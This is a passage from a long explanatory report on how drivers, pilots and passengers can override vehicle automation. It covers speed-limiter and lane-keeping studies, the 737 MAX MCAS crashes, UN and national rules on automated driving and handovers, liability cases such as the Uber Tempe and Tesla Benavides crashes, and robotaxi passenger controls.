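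Many owners also misunderstood their cars. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people in every group thought their system shared control with the driver. This mistake could be dangerous for a Tesla owner, because someone who steers away from a lorry and then relaxes may expect the car to keep steering when its steering assistance has stopped. Shared control fits what drivers already expect, which is a good argument for it even if its effect on their attention turns out to be small. It still needs a clear off switch for drivers who want no help.

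### Speed assistance with and without an override

Speed limiters provide the best evidence on how people use an override, because researchers can record when drivers press it and how fast they then go. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) identifies the local speed limit from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. Carsten and colleagues distinguish three versions. Advisory ISA displays the limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. Voluntary ISA holds the car to the limit but lets the driver override it, while mandatory ISA has no override.

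The University of Leeds and the engineering company MIRA tested an overridable speed limiter in 20 Skoda estate cars. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) analyses 79 drivers in and around Leeds and Leicestershire, who each used one of the cars every day for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. When on, it prevented the accelerator from taking the car above the speed limit, and could brake gently. Drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor.

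| Speed limit | Distance above the limit before ISA | With ISA | After ISA | Distance with ISA overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The reductions in speeding look disappointing, especially in towns, but overriding explains only part of this. Engineers made the limiter cut in gradually so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on level ground. Most drivers also came to rely on the feel of the pedal instead of the speedometer. As a result, much of the remaining speeding was just above the limit.

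The effect on faster driving was clearer. The 85th percentile speed (the speed drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance) fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads. These figures include the stretches where drivers had overridden the limiter. Speeds mostly went back up in the final month, so the limiter had slowed drivers without changing their habits much.

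New York City tested a more lenient limiter on its own vehicles. It stopped the driver from accelerating once the vehicle was 11 mph over the limit, but did not use the brakes. Drivers could press a dashboard button to suspend it for 15 seconds in emergencies, during faults, or in situations such as joining a fast highway. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, compared 270 vehicles that had the limiter with 270 similar vehicles that did not, for 60 days before and after the city switched it on. They excluded time when a vehicle was travelling 5 mph or more below the limit, since a driver stuck in traffic cannot speed.

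The share of this time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%, from 3.17% to 1.14%. In the comparison vehicles it rose slightly, from 3.13% to 3.43%, so the season or traffic is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Speeding by less than 11 mph did not change, because the limiter allowed it. In a further 130 vehicles with a history of speeding, severe speeding fell by 49%, but drivers spent slightly more time just below the threshold. That comparison covered only the 30 days before and after, and had no control group.

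A fixed margin of 11 mph over the limit is proportionally largest in low-speed zones, where pedestrians are most at risk. It lets a driver do 31 mph in a 20 mph zone, which is 55% over the limit, and 61 mph in a 50 mph zone, which is 22% over. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest a margin of 20% everywhere, which would be 4 mph in a 20 mph zone and 10 mph in a 50 mph zone.

Yahoodik and colleagues cite a Transport for London evaluation of speed limiters on buses, in which the time spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another. These buses had professional drivers on fixed routes, and speeding would probably fall less among private motorists who can easily override the limiter.

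### What happens without an override?

Carsten and colleagues studied overtaking by having 26 people drive behind slow vehicles on a rural road in a simulator, once with a mandatory limiter and once with an overridable one. Each drive also included stretches without ISA for comparison. The overridable limiter did not change how often people overtook, because they switched it off to do so. With the mandatory limiter, attempts fell by almost half and successful attempts by 59%.

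Fewer overtakes should mean fewer head-on crashes, but the remaining attempts became more dangerous. Drivers with the mandatory limiter were more likely to run out of room to finish, spent an extra second in the hatched area where the overtaking lane ended, and showed some signs of cutting in more sharply. The experiment does not show which effect would matter more on real roads. With longer experience, drivers might learn not to start an overtake they can't finish.

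Carsten and colleagues also forecast that if people could choose whether to buy ISA, and began mostly with the advisory version, there would be 16% fewer fatal crashes by 2070 than without ISA. If the government required ISA and abolished the override in 2045, the reduction would reach 42% that year. The difference overstates the harm of allowing an override, because the second forecast also assumes that authorities have ISA fitted to older vehicles and that every vehicle then obeys every limit.

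### Who overrides, and how often?

The Leeds drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance they drove, if we weight the figures in the table by how far they drove on each kind of road. Roughly half of the overridden distance was on 70 mph roads, mainly motorways. Overriding was more common among young drivers, men, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed. Council and company drivers overrode the limiter less than private motorists did in towns, but more on 70 mph roads.

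Lai and colleagues conclude that those who need ISA most tend to use it least. This is true, but partly because of how use is measured. Drivers who never exceed the limit have little reason to override a limiter, so those who override it often will nearly always be people who like to speed. It matters more whether these drivers slowed down even though they could override the limiter. Carsten and colleagues report that speeding fell in every category of user, and the New York results for habitual speeders are consistent with this.

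More worryingly, drivers overrode the system more often the further they had driven with it, and Lai and colleagues found no distance at which overriding reliably levelled off. A trial of a few weeks could therefore make an overridable limiter look better than it would after a year.

In New York, drivers rarely used the override. Cities Today, a news site for local government, reported about 600 presses over almost 215,000 km in the first pilot, or one every 360 km. Each press suspended the limiter for 15 seconds, which adds up to two and a half hours. Even at 100 km/h, vehicles would have covered only about 250 km in that time, or 0.1% of the total distance.

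The New York drivers were not necessarily more law-abiding than the Leeds ones. Most of them could already exceed the limit by 11 mph without touching the button. They were also at work, in vehicles whose speed their employer tracked, and the override ended automatically. We can't tell from the comparison how much each of these factors mattered, but a designer or fleet manager could use all of them. Yahoodik and colleagues point out that a manager could also remotely change the settings for a driver who keeps misusing the button.

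Some override presses will have been justified, because the limiter sometimes applied the wrong limit where New York's roads are stacked above each other or slow service roads run beside fast ones. The city corrected the digital map by hand in these places so that drivers would not need the override there. But there is no record of the reason for each press, so nobody can say how many corrected a mistake and how many were for speeding.

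### Why drivers switch lane-keeping off

An override that lasts 15 seconds may annoy a driver less than a warning that goes off several times on every trip. Drivers turn off lane departure warnings that annoy them too much. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early IIHS study of Hondas that owners brought in for service. Only a third of the cars had lane departure warning switched on, although all but one driver had left forward collision warning on.

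Cox and colleagues explain the difference partly by how often the alerts sound. Collision warnings are rare in normal driving, but lane warnings sound whenever a driver changes lanes without indicating, which many people do. The driver already knows they are changing lanes, so the alert adds no information and feels needlessly urgent.

Drivers have since become much more willing to leave these systems on. Cox and colleagues checked the settings of 2,384 cars at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Lane systems were on in 87% of them, up from 51% in a similar study in 2016. The rate ranged from 56% to 99% by manufacturer. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the increase to better designs and growing acceptance of such technology. Most of the newer systems gently steer the car back instead of only warning the driver, and many vibrate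 the wheel instead of beeping. The two manufacturers that still relied on lights and sounds had much lower rates.

Cars with the off switch in a settings menu were also more likely to have the system on than cars with a button. This is harder to interpret, because a survey of settings does not show whether owners are satisfied with the system. Putting the switch in a menu may stop people from turning off a useful feature in a moment of irritation, or it may leave them with a feature they dislike and cannot find a way to disable.

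The same study found that about 70% of cars with visual speed warnings had them switched on, but only 14% of those with an audible warning had the sound on. Drivers may tolerate the visual warning because it is easy to miss. IIHS suggests starting with a visual warning and adding the more annoying sound or vibration only if the driver does not slow down.

### When the system keeps coming back

After a driver overrules a system, it also needs to stay overruled for long enough. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how dangerous it can be when a system takes over again too soon, even with professional pilots.

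The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. MCAS had been taking its data from a single faulty sensor, according to a summary of the Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes how MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX before it crashed in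 March 2019.

The pilots had two ways to respond. Switches under their thumbs raised the nose again, but MCAS could restart five seconds after they let go. A separate pair, the cut-out switches, stopped the motor that MCAS used until someone turned its power back on. A pilot whose aircraft was tilting the wrong way would naturally use the thumb switches, but had to recognise the kind of fault to know to use the cut-out switches. The Lion Air captain raised the nose more than 20 times without cutting the power. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and landed safely.

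A lasting override is of little use if the person cannot undo what the system has already done. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the back-up wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that assumptions about the crew's response, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations, turned out to be incorrect". The faulty sensor also set off several other alarms at once. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) therefore recommended changes to how manufacturers and regulators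 test pilots' responses. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB wanted these tests to include every alert a failure could produce.

The software was only one of the causes, and the Indonesian investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and records. Boeing's redesign addressed the pilots' ability to override the software. The new version compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling back on the control column.

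Lane-keeping in a car is far less powerful, and a driver can usually brake, but the same principle applies. If a driver keeps steering away from the centre of the lane and the car keeps steering back, the software should treat the repeated corrections as a sign that it may be wrong. The action that people naturally take should also stop the system.

### When does an override help on balance?

Supporters of overrides argue that maps and sensors make mistakes, and that a driver can see things the software cannot. A driver may also have good reasons to overrule the system, such as moving over to give a cyclist more room. Those who want to restrict overrides reply that the software is usually right about the speed limit, and that people override it because they are late or enjoy going fast. Both sides are right, but about different situations.

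| | The driver is right | The driver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | They agree, so nobody needs the override. | The override does harm. A driver cancels a correct 20 mph limit near a school. |
| **The system is wrong** | The override helps. A driver escapes a 25 mph limit that belongs to the road below. | The override replaces one mistake with another, and may make things better or worse. |

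Whether it helps to let a driver override the system depends on how often the driver is right when the two disagree, and on how much good a justified override does compared with the harm of an unjustified one. Suppose that exactly one of them is right, and that the driver is right with probability *p*. If a justified override brings a benefit *B* and an unjustified one does harm *H*, allowing the override helps on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is three times the benefit, the driver must be right in more than three quarters of disagreements. If the benefit is nine times the harm, being right in one disagreement out of ten is enough to break even.

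MCAS needed a working override, even if pilots seldom used it, because the lives of everyone on board could depend on it. Steering is similar, because a wrong movement can cause a crash within seconds. The case is weaker for speed limiters. A wrong limit is usually a nuisance, though it can be dangerous when joining a motorway, and most disagreements on a well-mapped road probably come from drivers who want to speed. As maps improve, the share of justified overrides will fall.

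That is an argument for limiting the override more than for abolishing it. A 15-second suspension is long enough for many emergencies but too short to be much use to someone who wants to speed for a whole trip. It reduces *H* while keeping most of *B*. European Union rules also limit the override, letting drivers turn ISA off temporarily but requiring it to come back on whenever they start the car.

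There is less evidence than one might expect for the common claim that drivers would reject a limiter they could not override. After the Leeds trials, 54% of participants were willing to have ISA in their own car if its use was voluntary, and 56% approved of making everyone use it. However, they had volunteered for the trial, and they could switch off the limiter during the four months they drove with it.

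## What does the law leave to the person in the driver's seat?

With driver assistance, the person in the driver's seat remains the driver and is responsible for what the car does. With an automated driving system, they may usually look away from the road, but must stay awake, in their seat and ready to take over. Lawmakers have specified these duties in more detail than who pays or goes to court when a handover fails.

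### From a driver always in control to a car without one

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many other countries. It originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it at all times. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of the legal terms, the treaty defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road. The treaty does not expressly exclude a company or a computer from being a driver, but its rules on permits and conduct are clearly written for humans.

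Once cars could brake and steer by themselves, it became doubtful whether their drivers had the control that the treaty required. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 accepted such systems if they met the UN's technical regulations, or if the driver could override them or switch them off. The car still needed a driver, but the driver no longer had to perform every action.

Article 34 bis, which took effect in July 2022, went further by deeming the requirement to have a driver satisfied while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national law and any applicable international technical rules. This does not make the software the driver, as the glossary notes, and each country decides who is responsible for the driving. The article applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so a car that may legally drive itself on one side of a border may need a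 driver on the other.

In June 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission wanted engineers to design cars that almost never have to hand over control abruptly in an emergency, and that reach a safe state without human help if an emergency does occur. It should always be clear whether the person or the system is in charge, and the car should record this. The commission also thought that systems should adapt to how people communicate, rather than the other way around.

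The commission's rules on personal autonomy protect the choice to drive oneself, not a right to take the wheel at any moment. The commission considered it ethically questionable to oblige people by law to use fully automated transport if this meant submitting to the requirements of the technology. It expected drivers who can overrule the system to remain accountable. Germany's traffic law, which parliament amended in the same year, follows this approach. The person who switches on the system is still legally the driver, and must take over without delay when the system prompts them or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

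### Ten seconds: UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for a level 3 system. The version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) took effect on 22 January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods without further commands. The text reproduced by MarkLines restricts the system to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. While the system is on, it must drive "instead of the driver" and manage all situations, including failures.

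For an event the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to request a takeover early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. For an unforeseen event, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. Within four seconds, the alert must become more insistent and include a vibration. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts an automatic stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The stop can begin immediately if the car or the system has a severe fault. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

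The car has to keep driving safely while it waits. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, for a total of 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre from the request. No car can rely on detecting an object on the road that early, so the regulation also requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

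The driver must stay available throughout. The car must check that someone is in the seat with the belt fastened, and must look for signs of alertness such as blinking, open eyes or deliberate movements. If it finds too few of these, it must warn the driver, then request a takeover.

A driver can override the system by steering or by braking harder than the system does. The steering threshold must be high enough to prevent accidental overrides, which is the same problem of force and duration that designers face with lane-keeping. But the system may weaken or ignore the driver's action if it would cause an imminent collision. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, and the car must make sure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off. The two steering-wheel buttons in the Swedish test cars would serve this purpose, because nobody can press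 them without their hands on the wheel.

### When the person is still the driver

UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. According to its official text, these systems help with the driving but never take it over entirely, so the driver is still responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly strong warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. A failed level 3 handover ends in much the same way, but the legal position is the opposite, since the level 2 driver should have been watching all along.

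People in the driver's seat may not notice the difference between driver assistance and self-driving, particularly when both let them take their hands off the wheel. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that drivers can mistake advanced hands-free assistance for self-driving. They may then pay too little attention, or distrust the system and turn it off.

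For individual assistance functions, the main European law is Regulation 2019/2144 of the European Union, which covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers. It treats overriding a system and switching it off differently:

| System | Overriding it while driving | Switching it off | At the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent speed assistance | The driver can always exceed the speed the system suggests | Allowed | On again |
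| Automatic emergency braking | The driver can override it | Only through a sequence of actions, and separately from other systems | On again |
| Emergency lane-keeping | The driver can override it | Only through a sequence of actions, and separately from other systems | On again |

Switching off emergency braking for a whole trip is rarely urgent, so the law can reasonably make it slower than an override. Drivers can also silence the audible warnings of the two emergency systems without disabling anything else. This is sensible, since many owners used to turn off lane departure warning because the noise annoyed them.

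### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems. It needed two because countries belong to different treaties. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, such as the EU and Japan, approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and it binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established the global version by consensus vote, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

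Neither text yet changes what a driver must do. UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls Regulation 185 a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. For the global version, *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country next begins its own national process. A country that decides it cannot adopt the rules must explain why in writing.

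The new texts cover far more than motorway lane-keeping, and they apply to vehicles of all sizes, from small vehicles to buses and lorries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining that they rely less than Regulation 157 on strict tests with a pass mark. Instead, the manufacturer must make a documented argument that the system is safe, run an audited safety organisation and monitor its vehicles once they are on the road.

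#### The fallback user

The new texts divide the people in a vehicle into three roles. A driver performs at least part of the driving, a fallback user is ready to take over from the system, and everyone else is a passenger. *Automated Driving Roles* points out that, under these definitions, a fallback user must be inside the vehicle. Unlike the UN texts, SAE International's terms allow a remote person to be the fallback for a level 3 car.

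*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the car security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of automated feature: those that need a fallback user and those that don't. A feature that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new texts' term for a controlled, safer state.

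The official guidance on how good this stop has to be was still changing weeks before the vote. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a draft explanation under which features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. It proposed that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules while doing so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts also recommended deleting an explanation of how the two kinds of feature would handle such stops, because the working group had not fully explored the differences. The objection that merely stopping is too low a standard has therefore had some effect, but the details remain open.

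China's new national standard is more specific. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a level 3 car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside if its user fails to take over. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

#### Switching the system off

Before a handover is complete, the fallback user must be correctly seated, able to drive and touching the steering control. The system must also confirm that the user has looked at "the driving task relevant area". A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs divides this area into the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at just one of these could be enough, depending on the feature and the situation.

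This check could be too weak, because drivers tend to look at the display first when a takeover message appears, as they did in the Gothenburg study. If an approval authority accepted a glance at the instrument display alone, a driver could pass by reading the message. Requiring a look through the windscreen would be better, though it wouldn't prove that the driver had understood the traffic.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports checking the fallback user but complains that the draft did not define "awake" or "correctly seated" clearly enough. It also warns that cameras work less well in some light or when a driver wears glasses, and that recording where people look may conflict with state privacy laws. These difficulties are real, but they count equally against letting a driver sit back, because a car should not depend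 on a fallback user if it can't tell whether that person is asleep.

The driver may also have to take over when a police officer gives an instruction. Under British draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a system needs a strategy for responding to instructions such as pulling over or avoiding a road. The car may hand control to a fallback user if it has one, and otherwise may use remote intervention or let the officer drive it.

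#### Asking the car to stop

A person in the vehicle may want it to stop without wanting to drive it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides a separate role for this. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an "on-board operator" may ask the vehicle to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, change its route or deactivate the system. The system does the driving throughout, so the person does not face a sudden takeover and only has to decide that the trip should not continue.

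The draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation commented on would require a vehicle to stay where it is after a collision unless a road-safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States.

#### What the drafters left for later

The working group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version did not address. It also said that the provisions on deactivation and on the transition from automated driving to driver assistance need improvement. The transition could matter a great deal to drivers. Suppose someone is reading in a level 3 car when it reaches the end of its operating conditions and switches to level 2. The car continues to steer and brake as before, but the person has become the driver and must now watch the road. If they miss the change, they will go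 on reading when they should be supervising the car.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group foresees at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Who answers for the driving?

The answer depends on where the car is. The table, from *Automated Driving Roles*, shows how some places assign responsibility while an automated driving system is on.

| Place | Who counts as responsible |
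|---|---|
| Florida | The system counts as the operator for the purposes of traffic law |
| Texas | The system counts as the operator, but citations generally go to the vehicle's owner or the authorised company |
| California | The operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever started the system |
| France | The law relieves the driver of some responsibility, but the driver must still respond to takeover requests |
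| Sweden, in trials | The person who activated the system counts as the driver, even from outside the vehicle |
| Great Britain, once the law is in force | An authorised company answers for how the vehicle drives |

Software cannot pay a fine, so calling it the operator leaves open who pays. Texas sends the citation to someone who can pay, but that may be an owner who had no influence on how the car drove.

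Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the most protection to the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While an authorised feature is driving, they are immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. Instead, the regulator holds the company that obtained the authorisation responsible, and can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car requests a takeover, the immunity ends when the notice period runs out, whether or not the user has responded.

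If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. They can claim directly from the insurer without waiting for a court to decide whether the user or the manufacturer is liable.

Nobody can rely on the immunity yet. Parliament passed the act in May 2024, but in 2026 *Automated Driving Roles* reported that the authorisation scheme was still not fully in force. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services starting earlier under a separate permit scheme.

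The act leaves a difficult case at the moment of handover. Suppose a car requests a takeover because of roadworks. The user takes the wheel after four seconds, misjudges a lane closure and hits a barrier four seconds later. If the notice period was ten seconds, a user who had ignored the request would still have been immune at that point. By responding promptly, the user became the driver before they understood the road. A court could consider the circumstances when deciding whether they drove carelessly. A fixed period of protection after the takeover would be clearer, but it would need an exception for users who took over and then drove recklessly.

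### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, described a broader version of this problem in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

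Elish's main examples were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised mistakes by the people at the controls. Elish pointed to the confusing information they had received and to decisions others had made long before. Control had been spread across designers, managers and machines, but people still looked for a single person who had been in charge.

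Elish's argument applies to a case if the person had limited control but still took most of the blame, so both conditions need checking. She did not claim that operators are always innocent. Operators are sometimes at fault, and one objection to her argument is that someone who expects to escape blame may pay less attention.

#### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had programmed its software to wait one second before responding to an emergency. The company had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and the only one in this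 car, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The outcome fits Elish's argument closely, since the only person a court punished was Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. Her lack of control is more debatable, because she had a steering wheel and a brake, and investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had given one person the task of watching a machine that rarely needed help, which Bainbridge had warned people do badly. Vasquez was responsible for looking at the phone, and Uber for a design in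 which one person's lapse was enough to kill someone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family but faced no comparable penalty.

#### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was speeding and had overridden the system.

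In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, but first asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which she refused to do in February 2026.

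McGee had more control than Elish assumes, because he was pressing the accelerator of a level 2 car that he was supposed to supervise. The jury therefore assigned him most of the fault, but it also held Tesla liable for how it had designed and marketed the system. It could divide responsibility by percentages because this was a civil case. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and it is usually easier to prove what one driver did than to trace a failure through a company.

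#### Whether the rules prevent it

Regulation 157 and the British act reduce the risk of a moral crumple zone by making the car responsible for continuing safely when the person doesn't respond. The FIA supports this principle and says responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The protection under these rules is weakest just after the handover, when the person has legal control but may not have caught up with the traffic. Drivers at level 2 have even less protection, because they remain responsible even if the system usually works well and does little to encourage them to watch.

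Good records would help courts judge such cases fairly. The new UN texts require cars to store data about automated driving, and Sandhu and colleagues expect these logs to help establish who was responsible. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants crash reports to state whether the system had requested a takeover, started an automatic stop or received remote help. It also wants companies to report how far their cars travel with the system on, because a crash count is hard to interpret without it.

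The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asks for protection against courts treating a company's internal safety analyses as admissions of fault. It has a point, because engineers may write less frankly if they expect their words to be used in a lawsuit. But those analyses may be the best evidence that a company knew its drivers would stop paying attention. Without them, a court might have a video of the driver looking at a phone and little evidence of why the company thought it was safe to rely on that driver.

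## What can passengers do when there is no driver, and what do staff on board add?

Passengers in a driverless car can change the destination, call the company, open a door or ask the car to pull over, but they mostly depend on the software or a remote employee to carry out their requests. An employee on board can act at once, wake someone who has fallen asleep and help people out of the car, though some employees have failed to intervene when a car went wrong.

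### What the passenger controls

A Waymo passenger who wants to get out early can tap "Pull over" on the screen or in the app. The car confirms the request aloud and looks for somewhere to stop. The software chooses a place based on safety, parking law, the passenger's convenience and the effect on traffic, according to the safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The passenger can cancel the request or choose a new destination. If the car has stopped in a bad spot, the passenger can ask it to pull ahead to the next suitable one. Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but passengers must not touch them.

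According to the *Rider Manual* (2025) from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, support staff speak to passengers who ask to stop and confirm that they want to. The vehicle then pulls over when it is safe. Staff also help to open the doors. The emergency button above the seats calls Zoox, not 911, and a passenger in trouble could easily confuse the two.

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a button marked "STOP" between the ceiling lights that signals the car to pull over and connects the passenger to support. To stop the car sooner, the passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door, and the car should stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. If it is travelling fast, it may pull over instead. A light pull on the lever does nothing during the ride.

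Few passengers would guess how Tesla's "STOP" button and lever work. A frightened passenger will probably press the button and wonder why the car is still moving, while someone who only wants to get out at a red light might pull the lever too hard. Tesla could fix the first problem by relabelling the button.

The table compares the companies' instructions, including those on the help page Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*.

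| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the trip early | The car looks for a safe place; staff may call | Staff confirm the request, then the vehicle pulls over | The car pulls over; staff may call |
| Stopping in the lane | Not among the passenger's controls | Not among the passenger's controls | Full pull on the Cybercab's door lever |
| If the car stops unexpectedly | Stay belted, but passengers may judge for themselves | Stay belted and leave only if told to, or in an emergency if staff are unreachable | Stay inside unless told otherwise |
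| After a crash | Stay belted unless there is an urgent need to get out | Call support immediately | Get out and move to a safe area, if it is safe to do so |

Waymo and Tesla give passengers nearly opposite advice on what to do after a crash. Both can be right, since a damaged car may catch fire or be hit again, but a passenger who gets out may be hit too. Passengers have no training, and those who use both services are unlikely to remember which rule applies. Fire crews have the same difficulty, and a fire chief near Phoenix has asked the companies to agree on standard procedures because his crews can't look up each model on the way to a call.

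### Why a stop button is not plainly safer

A car stopped in a traffic lane is more dangerous the faster the traffic behind it and the longer it stays there. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 106 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 37 metres from 50 km/h. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, 200 drivers have to notice the stopped car in the first ten minutes.

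Even a request to pull over can go badly on a fast road. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) describes videos of a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas that missed its exit and ended up on a highway. According to the person who posted the videos, the car then tried to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph. A support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped seconds later.

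Sometimes a car should keep driving in a medical emergency, because stopping automatically at the first sign of a problem would leave the passenger at the roadside. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to a San Francisco hospital. Fortune (2025) reported that support staff noticed "unusual activity", called the car and alerted 911, and that the car took its passengers safely to the hospital.

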